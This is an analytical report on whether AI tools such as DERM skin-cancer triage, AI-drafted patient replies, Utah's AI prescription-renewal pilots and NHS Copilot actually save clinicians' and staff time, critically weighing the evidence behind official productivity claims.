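Dermatology is the clearest NHS example of software making a decision that a specialist would otherwise make. GPs in the UK send about 600,000 patients a year to dermatologists as urgent suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of them have it. A health worker can photograph the mole or patch with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics, sorts the pictures by risk. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, hospitals may use DERM for three years while researchers collect more evidence, with or without a clinician checking the cases it classes as harmless.

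Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has, in most cases, stopped checking the results from DERM, AI software that assesses photographs of skin lesions. The hospital says in *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* that this has freed over 35% of its dermatologist appointments for more urgent patients. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a government-commissioned study of four sites, estimates a larger saving of 2,600 appointments a year in a typical trust with 4,320 urgent referrals. That analysis compared DERM with a service in which patients see a dermatologist in person, so some of the saving comes from using photographs rather than from the software. Staff at the sites were unsure how much of the improvement came from the software. The evaluators estimated a return of £1.70 for each pound spent on DERM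 in hospitals, against £2.50 for photographs assessed by dermatologists alone, though the second figure relied on data from unusually good services.

The safety argument depends on how much a human check adds. At the four sites, dermatologists reviewed the cases that DERM would have discharged and overturned 754 (36%) of its decisions. Seven of the 754 cases proved to be cancer, mostly slow-growing basal cell carcinomas. The dermatologists therefore found about one cancer for every 300 cases they reviewed.

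In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate of missed cancers in the first three months of DERM's use at a trust in north-west England. Dermatologists there remotely checked 311 of the program's assessments and found four cancers among lesions it had judged benign, or about one in 78. Three were basal cell carcinomas and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing this check may be premature. The saving was also smaller, with 22% of the 1,230 lesions leading to discharge without a visit to a dermatologist. A dermatologist had still looked at those patients' pictures, many of which were unsuitable for the program to assess.

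Both rates are based on very few cancers, and dermatologists miss some too. A hospital that keeps the check can still free most of the appointments, because looking at 300 photographs takes far less time than seeing 300 patients. Dropping the check makes more sense where dermatologists are so scarce that even the photographs would wait to be reviewed, provided the hospital tells discharged patients to come back if the lesion changes.

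### The forecast that radiologists would become unnecessary

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that such networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was partly right about how well AI would read scans. A review that Lyth and colleagues cite found that AI working alone read standard screening mammograms as well as or better than individual radiologists.

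Demand for radiologists did not fall. Hill and Roadevin cite the Royal College of Radiologists' estimate that the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and that the gap will reach 39% by 2029 on current trends. About a quarter of the country's breast radiologists are likely to retire within five years. Prices also suggest a shortage. The average British radiologist's salary in their model is £113,962, and some screening services rely on outside readers to keep up. In Sweden, outside firms charge about €4.80 to read a mammogram that costs a hospital €2.70 to read with its own staff.

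Rising demand is one reason the shortage persists. English hospitals now take more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, and British guidance encourages GPs to request more because there is some evidence that this improves survival from lung cancer. Guidelines in several countries have also extended breast screening to younger and older women. But rising demand alone does not explain why software that can read mammograms has not taken on more of the extra work.

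Rules and responsibility also limit how much specialist work AI can replace. The radiologists in the MASAI trial still read every mammogram, and Gommers says the results do not support replacing them. British regulation treats the chest tools as support for a human decision. Senior clinicians in the hospitals that Ramsay and colleagues studied also worried about who would be accountable if the software missed something. In skin checks, DERM began to replace dermatologists' decisions at Chelsea and Westminster only when the hospital could let it act without them.

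So far, slow adoption has mattered at least as much. Nine years after Hinton spoke, a third of the English trusts that had public money to buy chest AI were not yet using it, so it could not have reduced the number of radiologists they needed.

Even wide adoption of AI reading would leave most of a radiologist's job, because radiologists also assess recalled patients, carry out biopsies, plan treatment with other specialists and train junior doctors. If reading screening mammograms took a fifth of a breast radiologist's time, a 44% cut in that reading would free about 9% of their time, enough to do at most 10% more of every kind of work. The NHS performed 1.95 million screening mammograms in 2023–24. If it achieved MASAI's reduction on all of them, and its staff read as fast as in Sweden, it would save about 59,000 hours a year, equivalent to 36 full-time posts.

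## Does AI that deals with patients directly reduce the demand on clinicians?

The skin-checking program DERM assesses only patients whom a GP has already referred. Other software is used earlier, when patients write to their doctor, wonder whether they need an appointment or run out of tablets. It can draft a reply for the doctor to send, advise the patient before a doctor is involved, or issue the prescription itself. So far, drafted replies seem to have saved doctors little time. Prescribing software could save more, but in Utah, where the state lets a company's AI renew prescriptions, doctors were still checking every renewal about seven months after the launch.

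### Drafted replies to messages

Many American patients can write to their clinic through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. In *Where is this coming from?* (2026), a study of how people find information around childbirth, clinicians said they did not have enough time set aside to answer these messages. Patients wondered how much to write, because each question might burden somebody. With AI drafting, a language model reads the message and a summary of the record and writes a reply, which the clinician edits and sends.

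Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tested how much editing such drafts need. The Dartmouth College team collected nearly 146,000 patient messages with the clinicians' replies, from 10,105 patients of a rural American hospital system. They used most of these to train small models, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to 700 test messages. They estimated how much of each draft the clinician could keep, and how much of the clinician's reply it already contained.

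Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the part of the test open to commercial models. Clinicians could have kept about 20% of the text in its drafts, and the drafts contained about 43% of what they wanted to write. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two shares into an estimated 26% cut in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated cut was 24%. Clinicians seem to answer the same message in different ways, so a draft can score badly and still be a good reply. A newer model may write better drafts, but clinicians would still differ in how they reply.

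The study did not measure how long doctors took to correct the drafts, although ICT&health's *When AI creates more work than it saves* (2026) reports that this often took longer than writing their own replies. The study only compared texts, and the hospital did not use the drafts with patients. But its scores show how a draft could fail to save time. Replies in the commercial models' test averaged 70 words, so a draft containing 43% of one supplies 30 useful words. If those are a fifth of the draft, the doctor would have to read 150 words to find them.

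A doctor who types 40 words a minute and reads 240 would take 105 seconds to write the reply herself. With the draft, she would spend about 38 seconds reading and 60 seconds typing the missing 40 words, which saves 7 seconds, not counting the time to delete the 120 words she doesn't need. A doctor who types half as fast would save about 50 seconds. The draft saves neither doctor any of the time it takes to read the patient's message, look at the record and decide what to advise.

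Seegmiller and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of AI-drafted replies in patient portals, including one by Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), found that the drafts saved minimal time. They also report that drafts from models without special training tend to be longer than clinicians' replies, so they take longer to read.

The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in content. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but the small models did so in only 2% of drafts before the researchers adapted them. The models offered a treatment plan in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. ICT&health gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking antacids and had persistent nausea. The draft suggested a change of diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who sends such a draft unedited finishes sooner, but the patient may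 need another message or a visit later. After training designed around the kinds of content clinicians include, the small models asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts.

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), cancer clinicians compared draft replies to 51 selected patient messages. They judged that newer drafts from two models the institution managed itself were better than drafts from the hospital record system Epic and would need less editing. The difference was smaller for correctness than for completeness and empathy. The study did not test whether the better drafts reduced clinicians' workload.

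### Advice before an appointment

Triage software could save more time than drafting, because a patient who gets a safe answer from it may not need a clinician at all. Many GP practices in England already ask patients to describe their problem on an online form, and staff then decide who should deal with it and how soon. According to GMJ News' *NHS Accelerates AI Rollout to Reduce Waiting Times and Improve Patient Care* (2026), NHS England is also expanding AI triage in the NHS App, which is part of a wider programme to shorten waits.

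An AI triage tool can spare many patients an appointment and still increase the total number of appointments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a week used to see a GP about a certain kind of problem. The tool resolves the problem for 40 of them, so 60 still need the GP. But because the tool is quick and always available, another 150 people use it who would previously have waited to get better or asked a pharmacist. If it sends 30% of them to the GP, that adds 45 appointments, for a total of 105 a week. The supplier could truthfully report that 145 of the tool's 250 users, or 58%, did not need an appointment.

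To find out whether an AI triage tool saves clinicians time, researchers would have to count all of patients' contacts with the health service, including calls, GP appointments and emergency visits, and compare them with those of similar patients without the tool. Users' reports that they avoided an appointment are weaker evidence, because people cannot be sure what they would otherwise have done.

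Tests of consumer chatbots usually don't measure their effect on demand for clinicians. In a Pennsylvania State University study that ICT&health describes, 34 people put 212 real health questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers medically accurate. An answer that is too reassuring can delay care until the patient needs more of it, and one that is too alarming can send a healthy person to the doctor. But the result does not show how many participants then booked or cancelled appointments, so we can't tell from it whether chatbots add to doctors' work or reduce it.

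An AI supplier is likely to be cautious, because a missed illness harms it more than an unnecessary referral. Data from Utah's first prescribing pilot provide an example.

### Renewing a prescription without a doctor

A 2024 law lets Utah suspend some of its rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the state did so for Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise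 it refers her to a doctor.

The software may renew about 190 common drugs, but not controlled drugs, injections or medicines that need routine laboratory tests. According to Medical Economics (2026), patients pay $4 for each renewal.

The agreement reduces doctors' supervision in stages. A doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. After that, doctors check a random sample, which the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz put at 10% in Fortune (2026). Medical Economics reports a stricter start, with doctors reviewing the first 250 decisions in each class of drug.

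Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The software did not recommend renewal in the other 28%, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

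Of every 100 renewal requests, the software approved 72 and referred 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. Neither doctor was satisfied with about two of the 72 renewals. These figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

The 91% is lower than the more than 99% that Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported at the launch. The earlier figure probably comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. The software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of those cases and its diagnosis matched in 81%, but the cases were new complaints, not prescription renewals. Company scientists wrote the study, and no independent reviewers had checked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

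### A first prescription from software

In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software issues the first prescription. The pilot covers only acne in adults, and only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone from five angles, and the software produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from treatments the company has approved in advance.

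Two doctors must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The software then issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards until the service reaches 500 patients. After that, doctors check only a sample. ABC News reports that they check 10% of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly checks.

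To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious harm to any patient. The first two stages must last at least 12 weeks in total, so doctors cannot switch to checking a sample before late December 2026.

### How much of the doctor's time is left

The table estimates the doctor's time at each stage, assuming a doctor takes two minutes to check a prescription. For Doctronic, it uses the shares from the first five months and assumes that everyone the software refers has a ten-minute video visit, which the company offers free.

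| What doctors check | Doctronic, checks only (minutes per request) | Doctronic, checks and referrals (minutes per request) | Nolla, checks only (minutes per patient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before issue | 1.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Every prescription, after issue | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| A 10% sample | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

If doctors check after issue instead of before, patients don't have to wait, but each check takes a doctor just as long. Nolla's figure halves at that stage only because one doctor does the checking instead of two. Doctors save much more time when they stop reviewing most cases.

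Even then, Doctronic's service would use more of a doctor's time than ordinary renewals if those also take two minutes each. Referrals account for nearly all of that time. With a 10% sample, the service would take no more of a doctor's time than ordinary renewals only if referrals average about 6.6 minutes or less. Reducing the software's excessive caution would help, and Oskowitz says the company can adjust it to approve more requests. But some referred patients need a visit anyway, and for them the software may have found a problem that a hurried renewal would have missed.

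If doctors check 10% of Nolla's cases, checking takes an average of 12 seconds per patient, far less than a dermatology appointment. This estimate excludes the time doctors spend reviewing every case that involves a side effect or a referral, and answering messages, which patients can send at any time at no extra cost. If one patient in ten sends a message that takes two minutes to answer, the estimate doubles.

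### What would make lighter supervision safe

Agreement between software and doctors in the early cases is only partial evidence of safety. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. If none of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages does, the upper limit is about one in 420. A service used by 100,000 people could therefore seriously harm hundreds of them even if no serious harm appeared in those stages. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune that a small error rate can cause real harm at scale.

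A random sample also finds rare faults slowly. If a fault harms one patient in 1,000, a 10% sample will include about one such case in every 10,000 prescriptions, by which time the fault will have harmed about ten patients. The sample can detect a general decline in quality, but catching rare faults depends on patients and pharmacists reporting them, and on the software identifying cases it should refer.

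The software must also have the information needed for the decision. In April 2026 eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians adds that a request for more tablets can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

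The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection for the first stage but not for the later ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives a fuller defence. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some medicines without a prescriber's approval. The fair comparison is therefore with ordinary practice, which falls well short of a careful review.

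The same memorandum accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main subject. For example, a pharmacy record might show that a woman collects her blood pressure tablets but not that her kidneys are failing. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, but not require either. A requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor and so no recent record to share.

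It also proposed stricter rules for some drugs on the list. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban would see a doctor after about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that, with current blood tests on file. These safeguards would make the service safer by having doctors do some of the work again.

Legal liability also affects safety, because a company that pays for its mistakes has more reason to prevent them. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI. But its terms of service ruled out liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state cannot waive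 federal rules, and asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

### New demand

When care becomes easier to get, people ask for more of it. A man in rural Utah who stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he had no doctor to renew them can now pay $4 to renew them through the software. This saves no doctor any time, because he had not been asking one for a renewal, and it adds a visit if the software refers him to a doctor. The renewal may still prevent a stroke. The state's memorandum cites one estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription, including its cost, so easier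 renewal could remove only part of that 30%.

Other new demand is less valuable. Someone with a few spots that would have cleared up on their own, or with a pharmacist's cream, may get a monthly prescription because signing up takes 15 minutes. Nolla hopes its service will free dermatologists to see patients at risk of skin cancer, but it will do so only to the extent that its customers would otherwise have seen a dermatologist. Nolla collects its monthly fee whether or not they would have.

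Neither pilot has yet shown how many of its users would otherwise have gone to a clinician. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", with many patients renewing a second or third medicine almost at once. Those renewals may have replaced requests to a clinic, or the patients may otherwise have gone without the medicines. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because the company was due to measure most outcomes in later stages.

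The state could learn more by asking users when they last saw a doctor and what they would have done without the service, and by checking insurance records for visits in the following year. If people who already had a doctor made fewer visits, that would be evidence that the service saved doctors time. More visits by people who had no doctor could mean that the service was working as intended, even though it gave doctors more to do.

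## Has AI raised the output of the NHS?

AI has probably not yet raised the output of the NHS by a detectable amount. England is a good place to look for an effect, because one government funds the service, sets its productivity target and buys many of the tools. The target is 2% growth a year, more than three times the average before the pandemic. Productivity in acute trusts rose by 2.7% in the year to March 2025, and the government partly credited AI. But most of the staff who now have AI tools got them after that year.

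### What the NHS is buying

In July 2026 NHS England set out how it would spend £10 billion over three years on technology and data. *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* puts the total benefits at £41 billion over the next decade. The money pays for a single patient record, an online hospital service and better cyber security as well as AI, so the £41 billion is not an estimate of what AI alone will add. The announcement does not separate cash savings from the value of freed staff time.

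| Tool | Planned reach | Evidence NHS England cited |
|---|---|---|
| AI triage in the NHS App | More than 200,000 patients within a year, all app users by April 2028 | 29% fewer people queuing on the phone at one GP practice |
| AI scribes | National rollout, starting with hospital appointments that need no overnight stay | The London evaluation led by Great Ormond Street Hospital |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work | 505,000 staff | A trial with more than 30,000 staff |

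The triage trial took place at a practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. A shorter phone queue helps people who used to ring at 8am, but it does not show that the practice needed fewer appointments. Some callers may have used the app instead, and staff would still have had to deal with their requests.

NHS England repeats the projection that AI scribes would allow 9,000 extra emergency consultations a day, which depends on untested assumptions about a single department at St George's Hospital. But the national rollout starts with outpatient clinics, where the number of booked slots limits how many patients a doctor sees. Sir Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, says that clinicians with scribes spend up to a quarter more of their time with patients. In the London evaluation, the share of the consultation spent on the patient rose by nearly a quarter, but consultations became shorter,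 so each patient gained less than two minutes of attention.

Hospitals also have to connect the scribes to their record systems. Rob Thompson, NHS England's technology chief, said in Digital Health News' *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding* that scribes work in hospitals when they are well integrated with the patient record but not when they are separate from it. NHS England plans to advise against separate products. Integration should save clinicians from copying notes between systems, but the speed of the rollout then depends on each trust's IT department, as it did with AI for chest X-rays.

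NHS England is also defending an older purchase, a £330 million contract with the American data company Palantir. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reports that the NHS responded to findings of "no improvement" from Palantir's hospital tool by saying its figures showed the tool had cut delays by as much as 28%. That is the best result, and a claim about the whole service would need the average.

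### Where the 43 minutes came from

Copilot works inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs, where it drafts text and summarises long email chains and meetings. In October 2025 the government announced the results of the NHS trial in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, saying that Copilot could save staff an average of 43 minutes a day, or five weeks a year. NHS England repeated this figure in June 2026 in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, which announced the purchase of Copilot for 505,000 staff.

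Forty-three minutes is nearly 10% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Forty-three minutes a day adds up to five weeks a year only for someone who works every weekday, with no holidays or sick leave. Over 220 working days, it comes to about four weeks.

Digital Health News' *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) notes that staff estimated the savings themselves. The government did not publish the method, but a freedom of information request reported in the magazine *Private Eye* revealed some of it. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?*, the savings figure came from 86 case studies, although the same evaluation elsewhere gives the number as 69. Participating organisations had nominated these cases as successes. Even 86 people would be fewer than one in 300 trial participants.

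The evaluation also included lower estimates of 33 minutes a day and four hours a month, or about 12 minutes a working day. The consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot installations to the British government, wrote the evaluation. That does not prove that Accenture inflated the figure, but the NHS could have avoided the doubt by hiring an evaluator that does not sell Copilot services.

The government also said that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. It did not get this by multiplying 43 minutes by the number of staff. Most of the total comes from national counts of meetings and emails:

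- Note-taking in Teams meetings accounts for 83,333 hours, which is exactly five minutes for each of a million meetings a month.
- Summarising emails accounts for 271,000 hours, or about 95 seconds for each of the 10.3 million emails that staff send in a month.
- A further 13,200 hours have no stated source.

These add up to 367,533 hours, which the government seems to have rounded up. The method assumes that Copilot saves time on every meeting and every email, including one-line emails that nobody would summarise.

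The figures of 400,000 hours saved a month and 43 minutes saved per person a day cannot both describe the same rollout. If 505,000 people each saved 43 minutes on 20 working days a month, the total would be 7.2 million hours. A total of 400,000 hours would be less than two and a half minutes a day for each person. The two figures are closer if "full rollout" meant the 100,000 users in the government's estimate of cost savings. Each of them would then save four hours a month, which matches one of the lower estimates in Accenture's evaluation.

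The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* reports another internal estimate, that the daily saving could free the equivalent of 3,600 full-time posts for patient care. If all 505,000 staff saved 43 minutes a day, they would free the equivalent of about 48,000 posts. The 3,600 posts correspond to about three minutes a day per person, so NHS England may have assumed that only a small part of the saved time would go to patient care.

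Copilot could be worth buying even if it saved less than 43 minutes a day. The contract costs about £120 million, or roughly £240 per person. If an hour of staff time costs £25, the savings would cover that cost on paper once each person had saved just under ten hours over the whole contract. But the contract is paid for in cash, and most of the saving is capacity-releasing, meaning that it frees staff time rather than money.

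### What other government departments found

Several other British departments tested Copilot and published more about their methods. The Government Digital Service ran the largest trial, with 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments. The Department for Work and Pensions compared 1,716 of its staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not (DWP, 2026). HMRC, the tax office, allocated 3,000 licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

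| Trial | How researchers limited bias | Estimated saving per day |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | No method published | 43 minutes |
| Government Digital Service | No comparison group | 26 minutes |
| DWP | Comparison with similar staff without Copilot | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | Random allocation, with adjustments for uneven use and for who answered the survey | About 12 minutes |

The trials with stricter methods produced smaller estimates. Four trials with different kinds of staff cannot prove that the methods explain the difference, but enthusiasm among staff would produce this pattern. All four relied on what staff reported, including HMRC's, which Office Watch describes as carefully measured. DWP had no data from before the trial, and its volunteers may have been keener or better with computers than the colleagues it compared them with.

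The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at what counts as time saved. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random. For a week, participants kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) counted time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

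This correction removed much of the saving. The estimated time saved fell from 1.2 hours to 0.7 for summarising a meeting and from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis. Generating an image went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, because people were making pictures that nobody had needed before. The NHS figure may include similar extra work, since a tool that makes briefing papers easier to write can lead managers to write more of them.

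The evaluators also watched 11 people do similar tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and did it better. They wrote emails 13 seconds faster. In Excel they took about four and a half minutes longer and did worse work. They made slides almost eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those without it. The group was tiny and the people may have differed in skill, so these results mainly show that Copilot's effect can vary widely between tasks, which a single average would not show.

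The department found no robust evidence that the saved time raised productivity, but measuring productivity was not a main aim and the department collected little data on it. Colleagues of the Copilot users had not noticed any improvement. Some users spent the saved time on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

The models behind such assistants have improved a great deal since these trials in late 2024 and early 2025, so Copilot may now save more time. Most participants did office work all day, and DWP gave no licences to its frontline Jobcentre staff. The participants resemble the medical secretaries, ward clerks, managers and finance staff whom NHS England expects to use Copilot. Ward nurses who spend most of a shift on their feet have fewer emails to summarise, so Copilot may save them less time.

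### What the productivity statistics can show

The 2.7% rise covers acute trusts from April 2024 to March 2025. The government called better use of technology and AI a key part of it, alongside changes to planned operations, outpatient clinics and emergency care. The government did not say how much each contributed.

The timing suggests that AI explains little of the rise in 2024/25. Scribes were used mainly in local pilots that year, and even in June 2025 a third of the trusts with public money for chest AI had not started using it. NHS England announced the purchase of Copilot for 505,000 staff in June 2026 and the national rollout of scribes a month later. The government set the 2% target in 2025, after 2024/25 had ended, so the target did not cause the rise either.

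Copilot can explain at most roughly 0.3 percentage points of the 2.7%, and probably much less. This limit assumes that all 30,000 people in the trial worked in acute trusts, which have very roughly a million staff, and that they used Copilot for the whole year. If each saved 43 minutes a day and turned all of it into extra output, they would have done 10.6% more work. Because they made up 3% of the staff, total output would have risen by about 0.3%. With HMRC's 12 minutes, it would have risen by less than 0.1%.

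Causes other than AI are easier to find. Productivity fell sharply in the pandemic, so part of the rise may be hospitals returning to their earlier level. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* also describes an extra £22 billion of funding, which the government announced in autumn 2024, partway through the year. Extra money can raise productivity if it fills a gap that holds up other staff, for example by paying for an anaesthetist without whom a whole theatre team cannot operate.

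Hospitals have closed more waiting-list cases since then, but that count excludes the staff and money hospitals used, so it cannot show whether productivity kept rising. The financial year to March 2028 will be the first full one in which most planned users have the tools.

The table below shows estimates of how much Copilot could add by then, assuming that the NHS employs about 1.5 million people, so that about a third of them have a licence. The right-hand column uses the Health Foundation's survey finding that British clinicians would spend about 27% of freed time on patients.

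| Saving per licence holder | Extra output if all the time goes to patients | Extra output if 27% does |
|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes a day | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| 12 minutes a day | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Even the best case is a one-time gain that would meet the NHS's annual productivity target for less than two years. A gain of 0.2% would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year changes. The 27% may also be too high for Copilot, because a finance officer who saves an hour cannot spend it treating patients.

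Even a large effect will be hard to separate from other influences on output, because NHS England is giving every trust licences at about the same time. If half the trusts had received them a year later, researchers could have compared the two groups. NHS England can still do this with AI scribes by drawing lots to decide which of the trusts that are ready start first, then counting the patients seen in each group. This would not delay the programme, since the trusts cannot all start on the same day.

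### Other public systems

Other public health services have better evidence for individual tools than for their systems as a whole. Sweden's breast screening trial provides far stronger evidence than the Copilot trial, but it covered only one task, as did the study of Singapore General Hospital's own scribe.

The Health Foundation invited speakers from Singapore, South Korea and the United States to its November 2026 summit on AI in the NHS. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Lessons from the world’s leading AI-enabled health systems* (2026) lists Samsung Medical Centre, the Mayo Clinic and Singapore's health ministry among those represented. Hospital organisations like Samsung and Mayo can choose their own record systems and decide how their staff work, while the NHS has to persuade more than a hundred separate trusts to make such changes. A strong result at one of these hospitals would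 show what a well-run organisation can achieve, but the NHS would still have to measure its own output to know whether it had done the same.

### The argument over the rollout

Ministers and NHS England argue that AI tools are ready and that delay would harm patients. James Murray, the health secretary, said he was certain that the technologies he had chosen would help cut waiting times. Their case is strongest on paperwork, which takes up much of doctors' time. A 2026 study cited by The Next Web found that resident doctors, who are still in training, spent 73% of their time on tasks away from patients.

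BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS* objects that the government is spending on this scale without the kind of evidence it demands for medicines. Before doctors use a new drug widely, it needs regulatory approval, a NICE judgement on whether it is good value and, usually, randomised trials. NHS England could reply that an assistant for writing emails carries far less risk than a drug, and that the software would be out of date before a long trial finished. Those are fair reasons to try the tools, but they don't justify quoting 43 minutes as a measured result. Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, told Digital Health News that the NHS must measure the results rigorously.

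The Health Foundation accepts much of the plan. But its deputy director of policy, Tim Horton, told the GP magazine Pulse that the NHS lacks a long-term strategy for AI and risks adopting it piecemeal, without benefits at scale. The charity's polling found that the public supports many of the new uses of the NHS App but is less keen on those that involve AI. If many patients avoid the triage tool, practices will have to run it alongside their phone lines and will save less.

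Staff opinion is harder to summarise. The doctors whom NHS England quotes work at sites that tried the tools early and liked them. Ragu Rajan, a GP at the Sussex practice, said the triage tool had given doctors back the time to use their judgement. One GP who commented on Pulse's report complained that NHS England had the money but was choosing to spend it differently. Neither source is a representative sample. Hospital clinicians interviewed for the King's Fund's *Seizing a rare opportunity* were enthusiastic about scribes, but many expected much larger time savings only when the software could also do the tasks that follow a consultation. A consultant rheumatologist estimated that these tasks take 7 to 14 minutes per new patient and thought that checking and signing them off should take one minute. Most scribes now used in the NHS produce only a transcript and a summary.

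On 2 December 2026 the Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, published *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?*, a report on how to use the time that scribes already save. The report draws on a meeting of NHS organisations, NHS England and scribe suppliers. It recommends that services decide before they start what they want from the time, such as fuller consultations, better records, staff wellbeing, training or extra appointments. It also recommends that clinicians lead the change and look for limits elsewhere in the patient's route through the hospital.

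A broad definition of value is reasonable, because a doctor who goes home on time is a real benefit. Several of the benefits it includes would not appear in the official productivity figures, so the NHS could use its scribes well and still miss its 2% target. A broad definition also suits the suppliers at the meeting, because almost any result can count as a success if the list of benefits is long enough. The advice to choose a benefit in advance is the best protection against this. A clinic that decides in April to use the time for two extra appointments per session can check in September whether it has added them.

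## Do AI tools give teachers time back?

AI tools save teachers some time, but much less than the surveys suggest. They saved teachers 25 minutes a week in one trial of lesson planning in England and 49 minutes in another. Because the timetable fixes the number of lessons, the saved time can only improve those lessons or make the job easier to stay in.

### How a teacher's week divides

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed teachers of pupils aged roughly 11 to 15. The table shows how full-time teachers divided their working time, according to the OECD's *The demands of teaching*. The hours are based on a 41-hour week, the average reported in Tushara's *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer*.

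| Task | Share of working time | Hours in a 41-hour week | Teachers who say they have a stressful amount of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 43% | 17.6 | 31% |
| Planning | 14% | 5.7 | 35% |
| Marking | 9% | 3.7 | 40% |
| Administration | 6% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Everything else, such as meetings, parents and clubs | 28% | 11.5 | – |

The hours are approximate, because teachers' estimates for separate tasks can add up to more than the working week they report.

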